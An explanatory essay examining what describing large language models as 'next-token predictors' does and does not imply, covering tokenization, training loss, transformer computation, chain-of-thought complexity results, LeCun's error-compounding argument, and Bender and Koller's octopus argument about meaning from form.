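# What "next-token predictor" does and does not tell us about large language models

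## What does it mean to call a language model a next-token predictor?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on neural networks called large language models. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. "Next-token predictor" is a short version of that definition. Teachers use the phrase to explain how the systems work. Critics use it, often with "just" in front, as a reason to doubt that the systems can reason or understand anything. Whether it supports that doubt depends on what the phrase refers to, which could be the model's inputs and outputs, its training, or its inner workings.

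### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts every text into tokens before the model receives it. English tokens mostly match whole words, often with a space attached, while tokens in other languages are smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia).

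Given some tokens, the model returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A separate step, sampling, then draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws "all", the program appends "all" to the text and runs the model again, and now "the" gets 0.77. Repeating these steps enough times produces a sentence, an essay or a piece of software. A model that generates text this way is called autoregressive.

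A chatbot's reply depends on both the model's probabilities and the rule for sampling from them, and developers can change that rule without changing the model. A program that always took the most likely token would tend to write formulaic or repetitive text, according to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Developers therefore use a setting called temperature, and raising it makes sampling pick less likely tokens more often.

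### Pretraining and the loss

The network calculates the probabilities using its parameters, the numbers it multiplies and adds. Most of them are called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta set their values by training the model on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. This first and usually largest stage of training is called pretraining.

CSET illustrates training with "Mary had a little lamb". Given only "Mary", the model assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training program compares these with the actual next word, "had", and a procedure called backpropagation works out how to change each parameter to make "had" more likely. The same happens with "Mary had", then "Mary had a", and so on through the corpus. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next words. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that in practice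 the program handles all the positions in a passage in parallel, and at every position it supplies the real preceding text, even where the model would have written something else. The model continues its own output only when people later use it to generate text.

Training needs a number for how bad a prediction was. That number is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used to measure information. If the model gave "little" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that token is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits. If it then gave "lamb" a probability of 0.5, the loss there is 1 bit. Full certainty in the right token would cost nothing, and a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10 bits. The average over "little lamb" is 1.5 bits, and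 pretraining pushes down the same average over the whole corpus. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T the formula is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which matches the definition in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) apart from the division by T. The logarithm makes costs add where probabilities multiply. The model gave the pair "little lamb" a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and that costs 3 bits, the sum of 2 and 1. So a model that lowers its average loss on single tokens also raises the probability it gives to the text as a whole.

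The loss depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct token. Two networks that give the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if they calculate those probabilities in very different ways.

### What a transformer computes

Most major language models use a design called the transformer. The 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* describes it as a set of columns, one for each input token. At the bottom of each column, the network converts the token and its position into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes up through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. The vector is therefore a running internal state for that position, which researchers call the residual stream.

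Most of a layer's computation happens within a single column, but attention brings in information from earlier positions. For each position, attention scores the relevance of every earlier position, converts the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum of information from the earlier columns. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the column for "it" may draw heavily on the columns for "chicken" and "road", since "it" could refer to either. Attention in these models never uses later tokens. At the top of the last column, a final matrix turns the internal state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

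A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a request. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early and weak model from OpenAI. It continued the sentence with invented political history about a president who resigned under fire. Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers adjust the same weights using examples of instructions with good responses, and using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This produces the kind of assistant that most people have used.

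### Three readings of the phrase

Someone who calls a language model a next-token predictor may be describing its interface, which takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes what he calls the bare-bones model this way, as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over tokens, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program.

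The phrase may also refer to how the model was trained. On this training reading, it means that developers adjusted the weights until the model predicted existing text well. This is true of every base model, but it describes only part of a chatbot's training.

On the process reading, the phrase means that the model does nothing between input and output except work out which token tends to follow which. An observer cannot confirm this claim about mechanism by watching the model's output or reading its training code.

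All three readings are true of a bigram model, a very simple language model that consists of a table of word-pair counts. (Models that count sequences of n words are called n-gram models.) To build the table, a programmer counts how often each word follows another in a corpus and divides by the number of times the first word occurs. Jurafsky and Martin use a corpus of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so "am" has a probability of 2/3 after "I", and "do" has the remaining 1/3. The interface reading fits because the table takes a word and returns probabilities for the next one. The training reading fits because these ratios give the corpus the highest probability, and therefore the lowest loss, that any word-pair table can. The process reading fits because the table contains only how likely each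 word is to follow another.

Such tables can reflect facts about the people whose words were counted. In a small corpus of questions to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California, "chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "english" does, because of what people there liked to eat. But a word-pair table uses only the last word to predict the next, and text generated from it shows this limit. A sample that Shannon produced from word-pair probabilities begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Any four or five neighbouring words could come from a real sentence, but the sample as a whole isn't about anything.

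Counting longer sequences improves prediction, up to a point. Jurafsky and Martin note that even the entire web is too small for reliable counts of whole sentences, because people keep writing new ones. *Infini-gram* (Liu and Min, 2024) takes counting about as far as it seems able to go. Its program searches 5 trillion tokens for the longest sequence that matches the end of the current text, then counts which tokens came next. It picks the right next token 47% of the time, so a pure counting method can be a decent next-token predictor. Liu and Min also found that neural models predicted much better when their probabilities were mixed with the program's. The two kinds of model must therefore make different errors, although this result alone does not show what neural models do instead of counting.

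### How an argument slides from one reading to another

Many arguments about language models start with the interface or training reading and end with the process reading. Piper criticizes a June 2025 essay in The Atlantic in which Tyler Austin Harper wrote that the models produce writing by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and not by thinking. The full argument would run roughly as follows. The model outputs probabilities for the next token, so what it does is predict tokens. Therefore, internally it tracks which words follow which, and that is not thinking.

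The opening premise is true, but "what it does" can mean either the job or the way of doing the job. Consider a pocket calculator with a small wrapper that makes it output next-token probabilities. Given "37 + 45 =", it assigns a probability of 1 to "8", and given "37 + 45 = 8", it assigns a probability of 1 to "2". It satisfies the interface reading, and it works by adding. A stored list of sums with their answers would also satisfy the interface reading, even though it could not add. Nothing about the interface distinguishes the two devices. Harper's conclusion about language models might still be right, but it would need evidence about how the models work internally.

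People who reject the phrase can make a similar mistake. Piper argues that ChatGPT and its rivals are not simply next-token predictors, because pretraining is only the first step in making them. A commenter on the column replied that all such models are next-token predictors at every stage, since later training merely shifts the distribution of predictions. The two hardly contradict each other on this point, because Piper is denying that the training reading is complete and the commenter is affirming the interface reading.

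### What "just" adds

Calling a language model a next-token predictor attributes a property to it, and adding "just" also denies that it has certain other properties, usually without specifying which. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the mocking name "Justaism" for this habit in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, and his first example was "GPT is justa next-token predictor". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) adopted the name in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They object that such dismissals often fail to state which capacity the models supposedly lack, so there is nothing to test. *Against LLM Reductionism* lists some of the unstated beliefs that tend to accompany the dismissal, for instance that the models rely purely on rote memory or cannot make plans.

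Shanahan wrote some of the sentences that people quote in support of the reductive view. In an earlier paper, he said that many tasks demanding intelligence in humans can be "reduced to next-token prediction". He now says that "cast as" would have been better, and that he never meant the word "just" to carry "great metaphysical weight". Casting a task as next-token prediction means putting it into that format, while reducing it to next-token prediction means holding that nothing else is involved.

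A language model multiplies matrices, so one could call it "just a number cruncher" as easily as "just a next-token predictor." Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, observe that nobody is tempted to call it a number cruncher, and they ask why the reduction should stop at tokens. They answer by appealing to what developers optimized the system for. The question is reasonable even if one doubts their answer. Descriptions at several levels can all be true of one system, and the truth of one is no evidence against the others. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, takes the compatible view that "next-token predictor" is accurate but misleads when people treat it as a complete account.

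### The boundary claim and its rival

According to the boundary claim, "next-token predictor" specifies the inputs and outputs that any account of a model's mechanism must connect, but specifies little about what happens between them. Scott Alexander argues for this in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, mainly by analogy. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. Similarly, a network shaped by training for prediction need not contain anything that resembles the question of which token comes next.

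The analogy shows that a simple objective need not produce a simple system, but it doesn't establish that language models have developed anything rich. Hussain and colleagues, who use a version of the analogy, acknowledge that the environment in which humans evolved may have been richer than a collection of online text, and that this could matter.

The rival claim is that we can learn a good deal about a model from its training objective. *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), by McCoy, Yao, Friedman and colleagues, defends a version of this view, arguing that the problem developers train a model to solve affects what it does well and badly. Even writers who dislike the phrase "next-token predictor" partly agree. *Against LLM Reductionism* grants that training on next-token prediction profoundly shapes the text a model produces, and Astral Codex Ten traces differences between human and machine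 thinking to the prediction tasks that each was trained on. The remaining disagreement is about how much someone who knows the objective, but has not yet examined the model, can correctly say about its behaviour and internal structure.

### When a description is informative

A description of a system is informative if it rules out some mechanisms or behaviours the system might otherwise have had and predicts something not already known. A true description can do neither. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how a model's text varies with an experimental condition, gives the example of a thermostat. It is "just" a bimetallic strip obeying physical law, but someone still has to measure its response curve. The paper treats next-token prediction the same way, as a description that is not enough to predict the experimental results.

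Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of two language models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice. The baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is poor at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict next tokens, so that fact cannot explain the difference between them. Saying that the baseball model "predicts the next token of baseball writing" explains the difference rather well, but only because it specifies the training text, which the phrase "next-token predictor" leaves out.

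How informative the phrase is also depends on the reading. For example, English requires "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", because the subject is "keys". The process reading is true of a word-pair table and highly informative. The table conditions on "cabinet" alone, so it must give "are" the same probability here as after "The key to the cabinet", and one can predict that failure without running anything. The interface reading, applied to a transformer, gives no basis for predicting the choice between "is" and "are", since either would be a next token. The training reading falls between these two. Writers of English mostly get this agreement right, so a network with a very low loss on sentences of this kind must usually favour "are". But one can't infer from this whether the network tracks the grammatical subject or relies on some cruder cue that happens to work.

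## What does producing one token at a time rule out?

Producing one token at a time does not rule out any pattern of text, even a sonnet or a proof, which has to fit together as a whole. The interface reading therefore does not identify any kind of text that such a system cannot write. Limits come only from how much computation goes into each token and how accurate the probabilities are.

### The chain rule

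Suppose a tiny language has three possible texts: "rain wet" with probability 0.3, "rain dry" with 0.1 and "sun dry" with 0.6. To write these texts word by word, a model needs a probability for each first word and for each second word given the first. Two texts begin with "rain", so P(rain) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and P(sun) = 0.6. After "rain", the probability of "wet" is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the probability of "dry" is 0.25. After "sun", "dry" is certain. Multiplying the probabilities for the first and second words gives the original figures: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

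The same recipe works for any collection of texts. To get the probability of a token after a given prefix, add up the probabilities of all texts that begin with the prefix and that token, and divide by the total for all texts that begin with the prefix. In the product of these fractions, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and only the probability of the whole text remains:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

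This is the chain rule of probability. Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that it makes writing token by token statistically equivalent to producing whole documents. The equivalence holds however the original authors worked. Suppose someone writes the tiny language backwards. They choose "wet" 30% of the time and "dry" 70%, then put "rain" before "wet" every time and before "dry" one time in seven. The three texts come out in the same proportions as before. Likewise, if a poet starts with the last line and revises for a month, some set of next-token probabilities exactly reproduces the distribution of the finished poems.

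A real network falls slightly short of this, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. It can make "sun wet" extremely unlikely but not impossible. Developers often exclude such unlikely outputs by sampling only from the most likely tokens.

The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but finding them may be very hard. Calculating them directly means adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ continuations of just 20 tokens, so a usable model needs some shortcut.

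### A text that is easy to write and hard to complete

Cao and Vempala give an example where no good shortcut seems to exist. Consider sentences like "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 and 97", but with numbers hundreds of digits long. A program can write these easily if it picks the primes first. It draws random numbers until two pass a primality test, then multiplies them to get the number that starts the sentence. A model that writes from left to right has to produce the product first and then find its prime factors. The correct next-token probabilities exist, since only one pair of primes fits, but nobody knows an efficient way to calculate them.

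The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can factor products of two large random primes more than 1% of the time once the numbers are long enough. If an efficient left-to-right model could reproduce the distribution of these sentences, anyone could factor a number by giving the model the first half of the sentence. So under this assumption, the output of any efficient left-to-right model barely overlaps with the true distribution when the numbers are long.

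The assumption still stood at the end of 2026, despite rapid progress by AI in mathematics. In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. But Ivezic (2026) writes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the 617-digit RSA-2048 is still out of reach of classical computers. In November people on social media claimed that AI had broken RSA, the encryption system that depends on factoring being hard. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that these claims were false. The actual discovery was a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, as Aaronson (2026) explained in *Now It Can Be Told*.

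The easy method works because the program still has the primes in memory when it reaches the end of the sentence. A language model has only the text so far. Its internal vectors are a deterministic function of that text, so they can't contain a private record of two primes chosen in advance. But if the model may write the primes on a scratchpad that the reader never sees, it can use the easy method. And if a user supplies the number, nobody can pick the primes first, and every way of writing the sentence requires factoring. The example therefore shows a limitation of writing left to right that applies only when a model composes a text from scratch and can't make notes.

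### How much computation fits into one token

Notes also matter more generally, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and so the chain of calculations leading to each token has a fixed length, however hard the question is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about this limit. They compare transformers with circuits built from simple logic gates, including majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input and the longest chain of gates stays the same length, so that most of the work has to happen in parallel. Transformers that answer immediately and store numbers with realistic precision can solve only problems in TC⁰.

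One problem that may lie outside TC⁰ is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses the mathematical version of this problem, the composition of permutations of five objects, and notes that researchers widely conjecture it to be outside TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can answer immediately for lists of every length, although a large enough one could handle lists up to some given length. The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the arrangement after each instruction, because each step then only has to apply one instruction to the previous arrangement. The paper proves that a number of steps proportional to the length of the list is enough.

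Intermediate text of this kind is called a chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering, where n is the length of the input:

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
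| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The proofs use somewhat different idealizations of attention. Letting a model write a few intermediate steps before it answers adds little to what it can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. On standard assumptions, a transformer still can't solve this problem in general if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

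In the construction behind the last row, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The transformer can't store the tape, but its output can serve as a log of everything the machine has done. For each step, the transformer adds up the past movements in the log to find the machine's current position on the tape. It then finds the most recent time the machine was at that position and reads off the symbol written there. Producing one token at a time, with the output fed back in, is therefore enough for any computation, given enough tokens. Factoring a huge number remains impractical because known methods would need far too many tokens.

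The separations in the table depend on conjectures, since nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* that training may fail to find them, and they studied a case where theory and trained networks agree. To generate text in their artificial language, a program picks a colour for the root of a hidden tree, then works down, giving each branch a random colour different from its parent's. The colours of the leaves form the text. For suitable trees, a model that sees only a limited stretch of preceding text will almost always write a sequence that no valid colouring could have produced. Gaitonde and colleagues compare this to code in which each function compiles but the program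 as a whole does not. A model that also keeps a working memory of about log n bits can reproduce the language exactly, and the transformers they trained to write such notes did so in practice. The limited-context models fail because they see only part of the preceding text, whereas the chain rule conditions each token on all of it.

A model can get more computation without writing more tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. These looped models can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. For these problems, the number of sequential steps is what matters, and a model can take those steps in its written output or internally while still producing one token at a time.

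### Does a low next-token loss produce good passages?

A model might predict single tokens well and still write paragraphs that go wrong. Cao and Vempala's main theorem addresses this worry with tests, called distinguishers, that take a prefix and the next k tokens and return 0 or 1. A test might return 1 if a calculation in those k tokens contains a mistake, or if they close a bracket that was never opened. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 on the model's continuations of prefixes from real documents and how often it does so on the real continuations. If an arithmetic test returns 1 on 12% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.10. When k is at least four, simple grammar tests can easily distinguish real text from the output of a model that predicts each word from the previous two.

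The proof shows how to use any successful test to improve the model's predictions. If the test's advantage is α, the correction multiplies the model's probability for each flagged block of k tokens by e^(−α), then rescales the probabilities of all possible blocks so that they add up to one. In the arithmetic example, the factor is about 0.905, and the share of flagged blocks falls from 12% to about 11%. Cao and Vempala prove that a correction of this kind, applied to one block after another through the text, lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/(4k). With α = 0.1 and k = 10, that minimum is only 0.00025 in natural-logarithm units. The chain rule then converts the corrected block probabilities back into next-token probabilities, so the improved model is still a next-token predictor.

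Nobody has to know the test in advance. Suppose a network has the lowest loss possible for its size, and some small test still has an advantage of ε. Then a slightly larger network with the correction built in would have a loss lower by at least ε²/4k. So if moving to the slightly larger size doesn't lower the best possible loss by that much, no such test exists. The loss starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, so it can drop by that much at only a limited number of sizes. A size picked at random from a long enough list avoids them at least 90% of the time.

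The result is surprisingly strong for an objective that scores one token at a time, and it undercuts the idea that good next-token prediction is only local. But it has serious limits as an explanation of today's chatbots. The theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design that updates an internal memory as it reads text. It does not cover transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each network size, while real training uses a finite amount of text and may not reach that minimum. The network's size grows polynomially with k and the size of the test, and does not depend on the length of the document, but its running time can grow exponentially because the construction goes through every possible block of k tokens.

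Factoring shows why the running time probably can't be made practical in general. A small test can multiply two proposed factors and check the product, so a model that passes every small test must factor correctly. The theorem permits such a model only because it sets no practical limit on running time. Much faster methods may exist for ordinary prose or arithmetic, and Cao and Vempala suggest that some kinds of structure would allow them.

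### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Each test in the theorem starts from a real prefix, but when a chatbot writes a long answer, most of the prefix is text it wrote itself, including any mistakes. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, bases a well-known argument on this. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000. Training can make e smaller but, in LeCun's view, can't remove the problem. He told a seminar in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

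Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and says the dispute is over the assumptions that errors are independent of each other and that the model can never recover from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

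If a model can correct its mistakes, its chance of ending with the right answer need not fall to zero as the output gets longer. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e = 1% at each step, and a model that has gone wrong notices and repairs the mistake with probability r = 20% at each step. In the long run it is off track e/(e + r) of the time, or 0.01/0.21, which is about 5%, so its chance of being right at the end settles near 95%. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a LessWrong discussion, argues informally that a model that reasons in writing can state a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can go down as well as up.

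Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on what counts as success. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates the compounding argument for a model whose whole output must stay close to a reference text, using a measure in which later tokens never undo an earlier error. That measure is reasonable for a transcript or a legal document that goes straight to the reader, but not for a chain of thought, where a mistake does no harm if the model later corrects it.

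The independence assumption also fails, though not always in the models' favour. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that LeCun's formula is only a loose bound for transformers, because attention lets them use everything they have written. But that text may also mislead them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Without written reasoning, however, even the best of the open models in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had a 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns.

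Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversations so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. The models did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less susceptible. The constant error rate in LeCun's formula was therefore too optimistic for this task.

Models trained to reason in writing before answering did not show the effect. DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in a single turn without written steps, while R1, the reasoning version, did more than 100. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did over 2,100. All of these 2025 models produce one token at a time, so generating text this way can't explain why the weaker ones failed.

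Under LeCun's assumptions, the chance of finishing without an error declines exponentially with the number of steps, but a model can still complete very long tasks if its error rate is low enough. Sinha and colleagues calculate that a model with accuracy p per step has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without error. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases that number from 69 to 693.

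In principle, e can be zero, because a model with the exact probabilities for a corpus of flawless proofs would write flawless proofs of any length. The errors have to come from a mismatch between the model and its target. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows when that mismatch grows with length. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target distribution exactly, training on next-token loss with enough data gives good whole texts, and the guarantee does not weaken as the texts get longer. If no setting does, the result can be worse than the best the model could have achieved, by a factor that grows in proportion to length. The paper also shows that any objective made up of per-token losses has this weakness in the worst case.

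Real language models are presumably in the second case, since no network captures all human writing exactly. So LeCun's worry has some theoretical support, although errors in this analysis grow in proportion to length rather than by his formula. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that the error growth people observe may come from architecture, data or optimization rather than a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

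### Models that write several tokens at once

LeCun wants to replace autoregressive generation, and some existing language models depart from it. A text-diffusion model typically starts with a row of blanks or random tokens and fills in or corrects many positions over several rounds. In multi-token prediction, a network learns to predict several upcoming tokens from the same position.

By the chain rule, the texts that a diffusion model produces have next-token probabilities, so some next-token predictor writes the same texts with the same frequencies. The order of writing can still affect how much computation is needed. A diffusion model asked for a sentence about a number's prime factors could choose the factors first and then multiply them to get the number, which avoids having to factor it. It could also fill in a blank using the text on both sides. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that transformers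 that attend in both directions can recognize more patterns in a single pass than transformers that look only backwards, when neither writes intermediate steps.

A model that writes several tokens at once can combine words that don't belong together. Suppose a model of the tiny language fills in both words in the same round, choosing each by its overall frequency. It picks "sun" with probability 0.6 and "wet" with probability 0.3, so it writes "sun wet" 18% of the time, although that text never occurs. To avoid this, the model must choose one word first and let the other depend on it, or repair the mismatch in another round. Producing one token at a time avoids the problem because each choice depends on all the earlier ones.

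In practice the approaches overlap. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, to predict one additional token ahead, but the model can still generate text in the ordinary way, using the extra prediction only to speed it up. Google DeepMind presented an experimental diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. By the company's own figures, it roughly matched a small conventional Gemini model on several coding tests and did clearly worse on a set of difficult science questions. The comparison is too loose to isolate the effect of diffusion, but it shows that a model can write competent code without producing it one token at a time. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the major model families GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama as autoregressive.

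## How much about the world can a system learn by predicting text?

Language models have learned far more from predicting text than expected by skeptics who say that text can't teach a system what words mean, or that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the writers. The writers' ability doesn't limit the model's. But a real network can still fall well short of modeling nearly everything people write about. Some people argue that predicting text well enough requires such a model, but their argument describes what a perfect predictor would need.

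### The octopus and the bear

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) sets out the best-known argument that text is not enough, which grew out of a long Twitter dispute in 2018 (Michael, 2020, *To Dissect an Octopus*). Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the intent a speaker uses it to communicate, and that intent is about something outside language. Someone who understands "Open the window!", for example, has worked out what the speaker wants to happen to a particular window. A text corpus contains the expressions but not the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

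Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to write in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. They say the octopus must fail here, because a useful answer requires matching words to real things.

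Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 what someone chased by a bear should do with only some sticks. Its five answers included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and holding the sticks overhead until one's heart stops. GPT-2 completed the prompt "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

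Two stricter examples make it harder for a model to succeed by luck. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do, and then has to give the output of a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large set of photos, with nothing linking the two, and then has to state how many dogs in a new photo are jumping.

### What happened to the predictions

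The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. In OpenAI's tests, when the prompt included some solved examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time. It was trained only to predict the next token, so it was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense. They had described arithmetic as an external world that a system must relate language to in order to interpret it. Either GPT-3 learned something about that world from form, or a system can add without interpreting anything, in which case addition is not a test of meaning.

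The bear example has not held up well either. Current chatbots answer A's question with coherent advice that a person could follow. They have had post-training, though, so they are not pure language models, and their training text includes a great deal about bears, while the octopus had only overheard two islanders chatting. The example is also flawed in itself, because A is holding the sticks and can see the bear, so she can match the words to the things herself. The octopus only has to produce text that is useful once she does so. Bender and Koller object that people keep saying new things, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is a good objection to a lookup table, but a system that generalizes can reply to messages it has never seen without memorizing every pair.

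Ordinary training data can't settle the Java prediction, because real code comes with documentation, sample output and unit tests (short programs that specify what another program should return). Bender and Koller grant that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developers first equipped it to recognize and interpret them. That condition looks wrong, because developers gave language models no special machinery for unit tests, and current models can often correctly predict what a short program will print.

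The prediction about photos is the strongest of the four, since nothing in the training data indicates which words go with which pictures. Even so, matching them may be possible in principle. Bender and Koller mention translation systems that train on separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences, and still learn to translate to some extent. If the relations among photos resembled those among words closely enough, a system might match photos to words in a similar way.

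### Recovering entailment from word statistics

Bender and Koller's claim also covers conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same across uses. Some aspects of conventional meaning, such as entailment, can be studied mathematically. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, as "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". Entailment depends on truth, not spelling, so if it can be detected in word statistics, form carries information about meaning.

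Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that it does show up, provided the speakers follow certain rules and the model has learned their probabilities perfectly. In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose John has one cat half the time and two cats the other half, and speakers know only the two sentences above. When John has one cat, they can only say "John has a cat". When he has two, they say either sentence with probability 1/2. The probabilities for two sentences in a row are then:

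| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| two cats | two cats | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| two cats | a cat | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |
| a cat | a cat | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8 |
| a cat | two cats | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 |

By the theorem, x entails y exactly when a speaker who has said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. Speakers who have said "two cats" are as likely to add "a cat" as to repeat themselves, but those who have said "a cat" are much less likely to add "two cats" than to repeat themselves. Someone who knew no English could therefore use the table to work out that "two cats" entails "a cat".

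Real people don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore extended the proof to what they call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers prefer sentences that give the listener more information, and avoid sentences that are long or otherwise costly to produce. For them, x entails y when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares saying y after x with stopping after x. The right side makes the same comparison after y itself, when saying y again adds nothing. If the two are equal, y adds nothing after x either. In a later correction, Merrill and colleagues noted that the test can also give a false alarm for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

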